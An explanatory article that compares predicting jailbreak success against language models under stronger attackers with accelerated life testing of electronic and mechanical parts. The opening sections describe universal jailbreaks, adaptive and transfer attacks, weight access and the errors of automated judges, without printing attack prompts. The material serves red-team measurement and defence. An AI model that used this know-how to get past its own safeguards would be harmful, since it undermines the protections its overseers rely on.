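# Extrapolating model failure under weak attacks to strong adversaries

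## What is being predicted, and from what evidence

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. Many also add filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. Developers and outside testers try to jailbreak models themselves, a practice called red teaming, and report how often they succeed. But a test has a fixed budget and a small staff, and the people who attack the model after release may have more time, more computing power or better ideas. The task is therefore to predict what a stronger attack would achieve from the results of a weaker one. Reliability engineers have made similar inferences for decades, such as judging from a few months of testing whether a part will last ten years, and they have learned a good deal about when such inferences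 go wrong.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 jailbreaks on the flagship models of four companies for the research organisation FAR.AI. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They drew 1,000 of the jailbreaks at random from a toolkit of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer composed the other 500. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain, and set the threshold at 75% of requests. They found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

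In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for the two models that held would cost at least about $14,000. The estimate assumes an attacker who keeps drawing at random from FAR.AI's toolkit, not one who studies the model's replies and adjusts. Timm and colleagues left out such adaptive attacks because they were too expensive to run at scale, but noted that they can work particularly well against the most robust models. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, reports in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that no tester found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red teaming, but says that someone likely will eventually.

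### Rates, budgets and access

The usual summary of a red-teaming test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of a set of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts requests that got a compliant answer, not attempts that succeeded. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 requests fifty times and gets exactly one compliant answer each for 60 of them. The ASR is 60%, although only 60 of 5,000 attempts succeeded.

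So the measure has to include the number of tries. ASR@N is the attack success rate when the attacker may try each request up to N times and needs one success. Model outputs are usually partly random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on another. Each request therefore has a single-attempt success probability, p. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and ASR@N is the average of this probability over all the requests in the set.

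N is only one measure of the attack budget, which may also be measured in queries, compute, money or expert hours. There is no simple conversion between these units. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a success rate at a fixed number of queries ignores how much compute each attack uses, which can differ by orders of magnitude. It proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, which puts automated attacks on one scale but leaves out human working time. Attack strength is a broader notion that covers everything that makes an attack more likely to succeed, including budget, skill, access to the model and the ability to adapt. Long before language models, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* described an attacker's effort as a similar mix of education, skill, experience, resources, computing time and working hours.

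A static attack follows a script the attacker wrote beforehand and does not change in response to the target. The attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence or adjusts it in response to what the target does. Using a second model to write the attack does not by itself make it adaptive. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive searches "dynamic", classify a single rewrite by a language model as static if that model never sees the target's response.

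Access determines what an attacker can learn from each try. With query-only access, often called black-box access, the attacker sends text and reads the answer. Some interfaces also return the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words, which can show that a change to the input brought the model closer to complying even though it still refused. An attacker who has the weights, the model's learned parameters, can compute which changes would help, alter the model itself, and run it without the filters that a company puts around a hosted model. Attackers can also develop a jailbreak on one model and then try it on another, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a transfer attack, so someone with query-only access can still benefit from work on the weights of an openly released model.

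Finally, a judge determines whether a response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

### More attempts, or a stronger attack

Suppose a tester has measured ASR@10 and wants to predict the success rate of an attacker with a hundred times the budget. If that attacker repeats the same attack a thousand times, each request keeps its p and only N changes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses the problem of forecasting ASR@N at large N from a limited number of attempts per request. Testers can check such a forecast by buying more attempts, as far as their budget allows. If the attacker instead hires an expert, or runs a search that learns from each refusal, p itself changes. The change may differ between requests, and its size can't be predicted from the formula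 above.

Engineers can speed up a product test by using the product more often. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week the median falls to about 10 months, assuming that faster use does not change how many loads the bearing survives. Making more attempts with the same attack resembles this added use. Engineers can also raise the stress on the product, for instance the voltage or the pressure, which resembles using a different or stronger attack. A unit fails when its strength drops below the stress on it, and engineers cannot work out how many uses it survives at one stress just from how many it survives at another.

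FAR.AI's test has an example of each. Among the 1,000 random jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues found 63 that were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another 1,000 random draws should yield about as many. Among the expert's 500 jailbreaks, they found 385 that were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The share of jailbreaks that were universal rose from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini, and drawing more random jailbreaks would not have raised it.

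Changing the attack also affects some models more than others. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker tries again over several turns. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but the multi-turn rates were 11.16% and 24.68%. Against three Amazon models, the multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single messages. Multiplying every model's single-message rate by the same factor would have given wrong predictions for most of these results.

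The distinction disappears in a model that Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) considered in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, where attackers are alike and independent, and breaches occur purely at random at a constant rate λ per unit of effort. The chance that the system survives is then exp(−λ × total effort), whoever spends the effort. A thousand amateurs spending an hour each would be exactly as dangerous as one expert spending a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues call this model very naive and leave the question of what should replace it to experiments.

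### Where the comparison with life tests breaks

An accelerated life test runs a product under harsher conditions than normal use so that units fail quickly. Engineers then calculate lifetime in normal use from those failures with an acceleration model, a formula that relates stress to the time or rate of failure. In Escobar and Meeker's example, a satellite programme may allow only eight months to test components that have to work for 10 or 15 years. They acknowledge that this extrapolation requires strong assumptions, because a curve can fit every data point very well and still give nonsense outside the range of the data.

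Security testers mostly extrapolate in the opposite direction from engineers. Engineers test under harsh conditions, where many units fail, to predict how many will fail under milder ones, where failures are few. Security testers often start with a mild test that produces few successful attacks or none, and use it to predict how a stronger attacker would do, who may succeed many times. This difference applies only to stress, since engineers often extrapolate forward in time as well, much as security testers extrapolate to more attempts. The direction affects the consequences of a mistake. Escobar and Meeker mention an expensive effort to remove a failure that occurred only under high stress and would never have happened in use. The corresponding mistake in security is to miss a weakness that appears only under strong attack, which leaves the tester falsely reassured.

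Unlike heat, an attacker chooses where to apply stress. Littlewood and colleagues examined the consequences of this when they tried to apply reliability theory to security. They replaced time with the attacker's effort, since a system that nobody attacks can run forever without an intentional breach. They also dropped the assumption of a fixed mix of inputs, on which reliability estimates depend, because attackers abandon what has not worked and invent attacks that the owner never imagined. It is also unclear whether the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next attempt given survival so far, rises or falls. It will fall if attackers try their best ideas first and rise if they learn from their failures. The two tendencies might cancel, which would keep the simple formula valid, but Littlewood and colleagues had no data to show that they do.

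They raise another difference that matters a great deal for language models, which is that some vulnerabilities, once found, allow many more breaches with little effort. A worn bearing in one washing machine doesn't affect other machines, but a universal jailbreak posted online works for everyone who can reach the same model until the developer blocks it.

### When two success rates can be compared

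Extrapolating from weak to strong attacks requires comparing success rates at different attack strengths, but many published rates do not support such a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and they must actually measure those quantities (measurement validity). To meet these conditions, a tester has to state what counts as success, what population of requests the test set represents, and what the attacker may do. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling protocol changes the rate even when the model stays the same. When rates are compared for extrapolation, only the attacker's budget should vary.

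A higher reported success rate often does not mean a stronger attack. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which varies the settings by which a model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, while a rival attack that searches using the model's weights reached 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that part of this difference came from repetition. Huang's attack got 392 answers per request and needed only one success, while the rival got one answer. With 392 tries, a request with only a 1% chance of success per try succeeds 98% of the time. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues resubmitted unaltered requests 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and reached 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% with about as many tries, though under a somewhat different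 judge.

The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in Chu's test set and found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. People can also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. When Fable 5 came out, SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have "liberated" it. Anthropic later maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both may be right, because a jailbreak can produce some forbidden answers without producing most of them.

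The judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded, is the hardest part of the measurement to keep constant. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, which one attack had drawn from two Llama models. By one author's labels, the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One judge put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, and another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked weaker. The judges agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them failed attacks. The 112 on which they split contained 39 of the 48 successes that the author had marked. At the low success rates typical of a weak test, the choice of judge can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of model. Larger differences were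 more robust, and every judge gave a second attack, which edits the model's internals, a far higher success rate than the first.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate. If an attack's true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. If two models both have a true rate of 50%, a judge that is right 80% of the time on each can still produce measured rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that model judges become less reliable when the attack or the target model changes, so a tester who has checked a judge on one attack can't assume the result holds for a stronger one.

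Judging errors become a bigger problem when each request is attempted many times. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 responses that people had labelled. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, which is respectable for one attempt per request. But if false positives occurred independently at that rate on each attempt, a model that never complied would show an ASR@100 of about 90%. Real errors cluster on certain requests and certain kinds of answer, so the inflation would be smaller in practice. How much smaller depends on the degree of clustering, which testers seldom measure.

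## How accelerated tests predict lifetime in normal use

Very reliable parts are hard to test because few of them fail. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures, not on the number of units tested. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Accelerated tests address this problem by making more units fail in the time available.

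NIST gives the example of a component that normally runs at 25°C. The engineers want to know what share of these components will fail within 100,000 hours (over 11 years), but they have about six weeks for testing. They therefore test groups at 85, 105 and 125°C for 1,000 hours.

### Choosing the stress and running the test

Engineers first choose a stress that speeds up the process they worry will make the product fail, called the failure mechanism. Heat speeds up chemical reactions and diffusion, high voltage breaks down insulation, and repeated heating and cooling cracks solder. NIST advises planning for one mechanism at a time and keeping the stress below the level that triggers mechanisms that would never occur in normal use.

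They then choose the stress levels. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference*, from a maker of reliability software, explains that higher stress produces more failures and so better estimates, but leaves a longer extrapolation to normal use. Using more levels makes the result depend less on the assumed relation between stress and life. A smaller share of units fails under mild stress, so NIST puts more units there, as in its example with 100 components at 85°C, 50 at 105°C and 25 at 125°C.

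Testing two stresses at three levels each, such as three voltages and three temperatures, gives nine combinations, and at the mildest of these hardly anything would fail before the test ended. NIST recommends testing only five: every voltage at the highest temperature, and every temperature at the highest voltage.

The table shows what happened to the 175 components in the example and gives two estimates of the median life at each temperature. One comes from a straight line through the plotted failures, and the other from maximum likelihood, explained below.

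| Temperature | Tested | Failed within 1,000 hours | Median life from plot | Median life from maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85°C | 100 | 5 | 3,500 hours | 7,300 hours |
| 105°C | 50 | 35 | 610 hours | 650 hours |
| 125°C | 25 | 24 | 200 hours | 210 hours |

### Survivors and the lifetime distribution

When the test ended, 111 components were still working. Each is a censored observation, meaning that the engineers know it would have lasted more than 1,000 hours, but not how much more. Leaving out these survivors would make the estimated lifetime too short. At 85°C, the five components that failed lasted about 600 hours on average, while the other 95 lasted more than 1,000.

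Maximum likelihood uses data from both failed and surviving units. Let F(t) be the probability that a unit fails by time t, and f(t) the probability density. A unit that failed at time t contributes f(t), and a unit still working at time T contributes 1 − F(T), the probability of surviving that long. If the engineers inspect the units only periodically, a failure between two inspections contributes the difference between the values of F at those inspections. They multiply these contributions together and choose the distribution that makes the product as large as possible. A unit that fails through a mechanism other than the one being studied counts as a survivor up to that moment, provided the two mechanisms are independent.

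This calculation requires a formula for F. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β), where α sets the time scale and β the shape. The hazard rate rises with age if β is above 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and falls if β is below 1. The Weibull suits products that fail at the weakest of many similar points. Another choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of lifetime follows a bell curve with spread σ. It suits products whose damage grows in proportion to the damage already done. A small sample is often not enough to distinguish the two. In another NIST example, with 10 failures among 20 units, both distributions fit almost equally well.

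NIST uses the lognormal distribution for the heated components. The two estimates of median life nearly agree at 105 and 125°C, where most of the components failed, but they differ by a factor of two at 85°C, where both are far longer than the 1,000-hour test. So the engineers have to extrapolate in time before they extrapolate in temperature, and the estimate is worst at the temperature closest to normal use.

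Engineers can sometimes learn from units that have not failed. NIST gives an example of a component that counts as failed once a critical property has drifted by 30%. After 1,000 hours at 65°C, all five units had drifted by less than 6%, but engineers could measure each unit's rate of drift and project when it would fail. This works only if the drift is steady and leads to the failure that customers see. NIST suggests also testing at least one group at high stress, so that enough units fail to check the projections.

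### The Arrhenius model

The next step is to relate lifetime to temperature, usually with an acceleration model called the Arrhenius relationship. Svante Arrhenius found it empirically in the late 1800s for the speed of chemical reactions. In this model, the reaction rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy. In a simple one-step reaction, the activation energy is the minimum energy needed for the reaction to occur. A higher activation energy makes the rate more sensitive to temperature.

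If a part fails once the reaction has gone a certain distance, its lifetime is inversely proportional to the rate. The acceleration factor (AF), the ratio of lifetime in normal use to lifetime under test, is then

AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

With E in electronvolts (eV), 1/k is about 11,605. Suppose a chip normally runs at 55°C (328.15 kelvin) and engineers test it at 125°C (398.15 kelvin). The reciprocals of the kelvin temperatures differ by 0.000536, and multiplying that by 11,605 gives 6.22. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the exponent is 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78. So 1,000 hours of testing correspond to about 78,000 hours of normal use, or nearly nine years.

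Real failures seldom come from a single reaction. Engineers usually hope that one slow step controls the whole process, but they can rarely verify this completely, so Escobar and Meeker prefer the term "quasi-activation energy". The Arrhenius relationship still has a long record of success in some fields. Escobar and Meeker quote a standard textbook's comment that if it does not fit in applications such as motor insulation, "the data are suspect rather than the relationship".

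Under the Arrhenius model, a plot of the logarithm of median life against 1/T is a straight line whose slope gives the activation energy. For the heated components, NIST gets 0.81 eV from a line through the three medians and 0.86 eV from a maximum-likelihood fit to all the data. In a statistical test, the Arrhenius model does not fit significantly worse than separate distributions for the three temperatures. This is only mildly reassuring, since Escobar and Meeker warn that such data can usually reveal only the most serious errors in a model and provide little information about errors close to normal use.

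Both fits look fine, but at 25°C the first predicts that 1.4% of the components will fail within 100,000 hours, and the second predicts 0.3%.

The statistical uncertainty is wider still. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the activation energy has a standard error of 0.076 eV, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.01 eV. Between 125 and 25°C, this corresponds to acceleration factors from about 1,100 to 20,000. As a rough illustration, if the median life at 105°C, near the middle of the data, were known exactly, the predicted share of components failing within 100,000 hours would be about 11% at the lower end of the interval and about five in a million at the upper end. Even this range assumes that the Arrhenius model holds down to 25°C.

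### Voltage, current and combined stresses

For voltage, pressure and mechanical load, engineers often use the inverse power relationship, in which lifetime is proportional to the stress raised to a negative power. The acceleration factor is (S_test/S_use)^n, where S is the stress and n is a constant estimated from the data. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of generator insulation that was designed to operate at 120 volts per millimetre. The engineers tested 75 samples at five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre, and 39 were still working after 6,480 hours, including all 15 at the lowest level. They estimated n at 9, which gives a factor of about 23 between 120 and 170 volts per millimetre. The factor would be 11 if n were 7, and 46 if n were 11.

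The relationship is mainly empirical, but Escobar and Meeker give a simple physical reason for it. If the insulation's strength declines as a power of its age, and it fails when its strength drops to the applied voltage, then its time to failure is proportional to an inverse power of the voltage.

The Eyring model comes from the physical theory of reaction rates and can include several stresses. Its temperature part is the Arrhenius formula multiplied by the absolute temperature raised to some power m. This extra term usually makes little difference. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, a device that runs at 90°C is tested at 160°C, and the activation energy is 1.2 eV. The acceleration factor is 491 under Arrhenius and 586 under Eyring with m = 1. The difference is smaller in practice, because engineers who fit the Eyring model to data also estimate a different activation energy, which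 offsets part of the change.

To include a second stress X, such as the logarithm of voltage, the Eyring model multiplies the rate by exp(bX + cX/kT). The constant c describes an interaction, in which the effect of one stress depends on the level of the other. If c is zero, engineers can calculate a separate acceleration factor for each stress and multiply them. NIST reports that most models in use leave out interactions and that this seems to work in most published examples, at least as a first approximation.

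Black's equation is a well-known case with two stresses. It describes electromigration, in which an electric current gradually moves the atoms of a thin metal conductor until gaps open in it. The equation is

time to failure = A × J^(−n) × exp(E/kT),

where J is the current density and A is a constant that cancels out of the acceleration factor. It combines an inverse power relationship for current with the Arrhenius relationship for temperature. According to NIST, n is commonly around 2 and E is typically between 0.5 and 1.2 eV. With n = 2, doubling the current density shortens life by a factor of four. If the engineers also raise the temperature from 55 to 125°C and the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the combined factor is 4 × 78, or about 310.

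Some failure mechanisms also have a threshold. *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, from the chip industry consortium International SEMATECH, includes a critical current density below which failure does not occur. An inverse power curve has no such threshold, so at low currents it would predict failures that never happen.

### Time rescaling and proportional hazards

All these calculations assume that stress only rescales time. If the acceleration factor is 10, every unit fails in a tenth of the time it would have taken in use. The time by which 1% of units fail shrinks by the same factor as the time by which half fail, and the shape of the lifetime distribution stays the same. In symbols, F_test(t) = F_use(AF × t). Stress therefore changes the Weibull's α but not its β, and the lognormal's median but not its σ.

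The simplest way to accelerate a test is to increase the rate of use. Escobar and Meeker cite tests of electrical insulation in which raising the voltage frequency from 60 to 412 hertz shortened life by a factor of about 6.9, the ratio of the two frequencies. But some copier parts last for more cycles when the machine prints faster, and a toaster needs to cool between uses, so the ratio of use rates does not give the right acceleration factor for these products.

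For heat, the assumption holds when a single reaction leads to failure and temperature changes only its speed. Engineers can check it by plotting the failures from each group on axes that turn the chosen distribution into a straight line. If stress only rescales time, the groups' lines should be roughly parallel. The heated components passed this check, although the 85°C line rested on only five failures. The assumption is still restrictive. *Statistical Considerations in Predicting Operating Life from Accelerated Life Tests* (1988), a paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories, says in its abstract that most physically plausible models require highly nonlinear transformations, not a single multiplier.

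The proportional hazards model instead assumes that stress multiplies the hazard rate by the same factor at every age. Medical researchers often use it because it lets them compare groups of patients without choosing a lifetime distribution. NIST notes that engineers use it much less.

The two assumptions agree only for the Weibull distribution, where the hazard multiplier equals the acceleration factor raised to the power β. With an acceleration factor of 10, the hazard rate rises 100-fold if β is 2 and about threefold if β is 0.5.

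For other distributions, the choice affects the prediction. Suppose that lifetimes in normal use are lognormal with σ = 1, and that the test stress multiplies the hazard rate by 10. The stress then shortens the time by which half the units fail by a factor of 4.5, but the time by which 1% fail by a factor of only 2.1. Engineers who used the factor measured at the median to predict when 1% of units will fail in normal use would overestimate that time by a factor of about two. This error matters because manufacturers usually care more about early failures than about the median.

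The spread of lifetimes can also change with stress. In metal fatigue tests, it is typically wider at low stress than at high stress. Escobar and Meeker allow for this in analysing superalloy data, although the evidence for it in that data set is weak. They do so because assuming a constant spread could make the metal look safer at low stress than it is.

### Raising the stress in steps

In the tests described so far, each unit stays at one level of stress. In a step-stress test, engineers start at a mild level, hold it for a set time, raise it for the units still working, and repeat. They don't need to know beforehand which level will produce failures, because they can keep raising the stress until units fail. Engineers also use rising stress to find a product's weak points, without calculating a lifetime from the results.

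To calculate a lifetime, engineers have to combine the time a unit spent at different stress levels. The cumulative exposure model assumes that a unit's remaining life depends only on its total exposure so far and the present stress, not on how the exposure built up. If stress only rescales time, engineers can convert the time at each level to equivalent hours of normal use and add them up.

Suppose a chip that normally runs at 55°C has an activation energy of 0.7 eV and spends 200 hours each at 85, 105 and 125°C. The acceleration factors are about 8, 26 and 78, so the three steps equal roughly 1,600, 5,300 and 15,500 hours of normal use, or 22,400 hours in total. The model also gives each surviving unit an effective age at the start of a new step. The 200 hours at 85°C age the chip as much as 60 hours at 105°C would, so it starts the second step with an effective age of 60 hours.

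If the engineers don't know the activation energy, they look for the value that makes the converted lifetimes of all the units fit a single distribution. If every unit follows the same schedule, age and stress rise together, and they may be unable to tell from the data whether a late failure came from wear or from the higher stress. Testing groups of units on different schedules helps separate the two effects.

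Miner's rule applies the same idea to metal fatigue. If a part would survive N cycles at a given load, then n cycles at that load use up a fraction n/N of its life, and the part fails when the fractions from all loads add up to one. A part that has used 40% of its life under a heavy load has 60% left under a light one. Neither Miner's rule nor the cumulative exposure model accounts for the order of the stresses, so both can give wrong predictions if an early stress changes how the part responds to later ones.

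### How much depends on one constant

The earlier result of 78,000 hours depended on an activation energy of 0.7 eV, an average that semiconductor makers often use when they have no figure for the particular failure mechanism. The table repeats the calculation from 55 to 125°C with a lower and a higher activation energy. Its last column gives the estimated failure rate in normal use if one chip fails in a million chip-hours of testing, for example 1,000 chips tested for 1,000 hours each.

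| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 test hours stand for | Failures per billion hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 12,000 hours (1.4 years) | 83 |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 78,000 hours (8.9 years) | 13 |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 500,000 hours (57 years) | 2 |

The test data are the same in every row, but the predicted lifetime varies by a factor of about 40. Each additional 0.1 eV of activation energy nearly doubles the predicted lifetime. All three activation energies are plausible for electronic parts, since NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 eV up to 1.5 eV or more.

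A test at a single temperature cannot determine the activation energy, because it does not show how lifetime changes with temperature. Engineers who have only such a test take the value from earlier work. *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), from the chip industry's standards body, JEDEC, lists activation energies and acceleration factors for different failure mechanisms, for use when the only data come from accelerated tests. Engineers using its method estimate a failure rate for each mechanism and add the rates, instead of applying one average activation energy to all of them.

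Adding a confidence level does not remove this dependence on the activation energy. In *calculation semiconductor failure rates*, the chipmaker Renesas converts test hours to hours of use with the Arrhenius factor and then applies a statistical allowance for the small number of failures. The allowance covers the chance that the tested chips were unusually good or bad, but not an error in the activation energy, which Renesas enters into the formula as if it were known.

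A milder test makes the predicted lifetime less dependent on the assumed activation energy. At 85°C instead of 125°C, the acceleration factor for the same chip is about 3 with 0.4 eV and 19 with 1.0 eV, a sixfold difference instead of a fortyfold one. But 1,000 test hours would then represent only 3,000 to 19,000 hours of use, and fewer chips would fail during the test.

Engineers disagree about how large an acceleration factor they can trust. Escobar and Meeker quote R. A. Evans, who considered factors of 10 reasonable but wrote that "factors much larger than that tend to be figments of the imagination". But NIST describes routine production tests for electromigration with factors from several hundred to several thousand. Those factors come from earlier tests of the same mechanism, which are better support than an industry average. However, those tests also had to extrapolate to normal use,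 unless someone followed parts in the field long enough to check.

The form of the model can matter as much as its constants. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of metal springs in which engineers estimated how many compressions it would take for 10% of the springs to fail. The estimate was 900 million when the model used the logarithm of the compression distance, as is usual for fatigue, but 84 million when it used the distance itself. The data favoured the logarithm but could not rule out the other form. The engineers' experience with similar materials and the same kind of failure also supported the logarithm, but Escobar and Meeker note that a cautious designer could plan for the lower figure.

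## How a change of failure mechanism defeats the extrapolation

An acceleration model describes how stress affects one failure mechanism. If a different mechanism dominates in normal use than in the test, engineers are measuring one process to predict another. The test stress can cause failures that never occur in use, or hide failures that do. Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned engineers about this kind of extrapolation in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, and in other work they describe several tests in which it went wrong.

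### Failures that occur only in the test

One of these tests was of plastic insulation for electromagnets. Escobar and Meeker report that the engineers wanted to know how long the insulation would last at about 50 kilovolts per millimetre, and tested samples at five levels from 100 to 361. The data from the four lower levels roughly followed the straight line that the inverse power relationship predicts, but the data from 361 did not. Insulation engineers thought the cause was probably heat buildup, which did not matter at lower voltages, and the statisticians left that group out of the analysis.

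Keeping a group of unusually early failures in the data raises the predicted life, even though it may seem the cautious choice. If a new mechanism shortens life only at the highest stress, it steepens the fitted line, and a steeper line gives a longer life when engineers extend it down to normal use. Meeker (2016) makes the same point about the insulation test in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, warning that engineers who don't recognise a new failure mode at high stress will draw conclusions that are too optimistic.

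Engineers tested light-emitting diodes (LEDs) at six combinations of temperature and current to predict their life at 20°C and 20 milliamps. They counted an LED as failed when its light output fell to 60% of the starting value. No LED dimmed that much during the test, so the engineers projected each one's decline forward. At the harshest combination, 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mode appeared. When the engineers first included the data from that combination, they got physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

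Escobar and Meeker describe a related analysis of LED life in which the model included an interaction between temperature and current because this fitted the harshest conditions better. The model then predicted a shorter life in normal use than in the test. The mistake was easy to notice because milder conditions should not wear out an LED faster. A smaller error of the same kind would have given a believable prediction and been harder to notice.

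Plastics and adhesives have a more abrupt limit, the glass transition temperature. Below it, a polymer is hard and its molecules can barely move past one another. Above it, the polymer is soft, and water and oxygen usually diffuse through it faster. An activation energy measured above the transition may therefore be wrong below it. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a power component with an adhesive bond, to be tested at 120°C for use at 50°C. Experience suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, which gives acceleration factors from 13 to 46. But if the adhesive's glass transition lay between 50 and 120°C, as it does for some epoxies, the right factor could fall outside this range.

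Even without a transition, heat can speed up several processes at once. In a webinar on heat ageing, Sepe points out that the usual test methods attribute every change in a plastic's properties to the one mechanism under study, such as oxidation, when others may have contributed.

### Failures that the test hides

Increasing a stress that speeds up one kind of failure can delay another. Humidity speeds up corrosion, so engineers often test electronics in damp air. But some products fail by drying out, which damp air would delay. Escobar and Meeker note that engineers speed up tests of these products by lowering the humidity. Temperature can work the same way. Charging a lithium-ion battery in the cold can deposit metallic lithium inside it, and a test in a hot chamber would miss this damage.

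A failure may also occur only within a narrow range of conditions. Porter, a test engineer, describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well above and below it. Tests at one or two fixed temperatures would not have revealed the problem before the valves reached customers.

Meeker describes two cases in which misleading test results proved expensive. In the mid-1980s, General Electric developed a cheaper compressor for its refrigerators and stopped accelerated testing after a year without failures. By 1987 more than a million were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half, and nearly all would have failed early. The company spent more than $450 million replacing every compressor it could find.

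The other case is a lead-acid battery that AT&T introduced in 1972. Engineers predicted from an accelerated test that it would last 70 years. Hundreds of thousands went into service during the 1970s, but problems began in 1978 and a large proportion needed replacement. Meeker does not say which mechanism caused the failures in either case, so the two cases are clear examples of failed predictions but weaker evidence that a change of mechanism was the reason.

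Testing more units under the same conditions reduces the statistical uncertainty about the failures that the test produces, but it gives no information about a mechanism that the test suppresses.

### Why competing mechanisms bend the line

The insulation test is an example of a more general result. Suppose that either of two independent mechanisms can make a unit fail, each at a constant hazard rate. The total rate is then the sum of the two:

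r = r₁ + r₂.

Suppose also that each rate follows the Arrhenius model. Writing x for 1/kT, each rate is proportional to exp(−Ex), with its own activation energy E. A plot of ln r₁ or ln r₂ against x is a straight line with slope −E₁ or −E₂. The slope of the logarithm of the total rate is

−(w₁E₁ + w₂E₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of failures that each mechanism causes. As the temperature rises, the mechanism with the higher activation energy causes a larger share, so the slope becomes steeper. Differentiating again gives

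w₁w₂(E₁ − E₂)²,

which is positive whenever the activation energies differ. The curve is therefore convex. A straight line through two points on a convex curve lies above it between the points and below it everywhere else. Engineers who extend such a line will predict too few failures, whether they extend it to higher or lower temperatures.

The following table is an original calculation using invented numbers. One mechanism has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and a rate of 1 at 55°C, in arbitrary units. The other has an activation energy of 1.2 eV and a rate of 0.01 at the same temperature.

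| Temperature | Rate of 0.3 eV mechanism | Rate of 1.2 eV mechanism | Total rate | Share of failures from 1.2 eV mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55°C | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 85°C | 2.43 | 0.35 | 2.78 | 13% |
| 125°C | 6.46 | 17.39 | 23.8 | 73% |

A line through the totals at 55 and 85°C predicts a rate of 8.5 at 125°C, but the true rate is 23.8. Security testing usually extrapolates in this direction, from mild to harsh conditions. A line through the totals at 85 and 125°C predicts a rate of 0.39 at 55°C, but the true rate is 1.01, so engineers would expect the product to last 2.6 times as long as it does. They would estimate the activation energy at 0.66 eV, which matches neither mechanism but would look normal for an electronic part.

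The error grows quickly as test conditions move further from normal use. At 125 and 150°C, the 1.2 eV mechanism causes most of the failures. A line through the failure rates at those two temperatures gives a rate of 0.033 at 55°C, about 31 times too low.

The bias reverses when failure requires two steps in turn. Moisture may have to diffuse through a chip's packaging before it can corrode the metal inside, for example. The times for the two steps then add, and the slower step largely determines the total:

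time to failure = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂.

In this case the logarithm of the time is convex, so the logarithm of the rate is concave, and a straight line extrapolated in either direction predicts too many failures. With the same two rates as in the table, the combined rate is 0.0099 at 55°C, 0.31 at 85°C and 4.7 at 125°C. The line through the rates at the two higher temperatures predicts 0.025 at 55°C, 2.6 times too high. This error is on the safe side, but it may lead a manufacturer to reject a good design.

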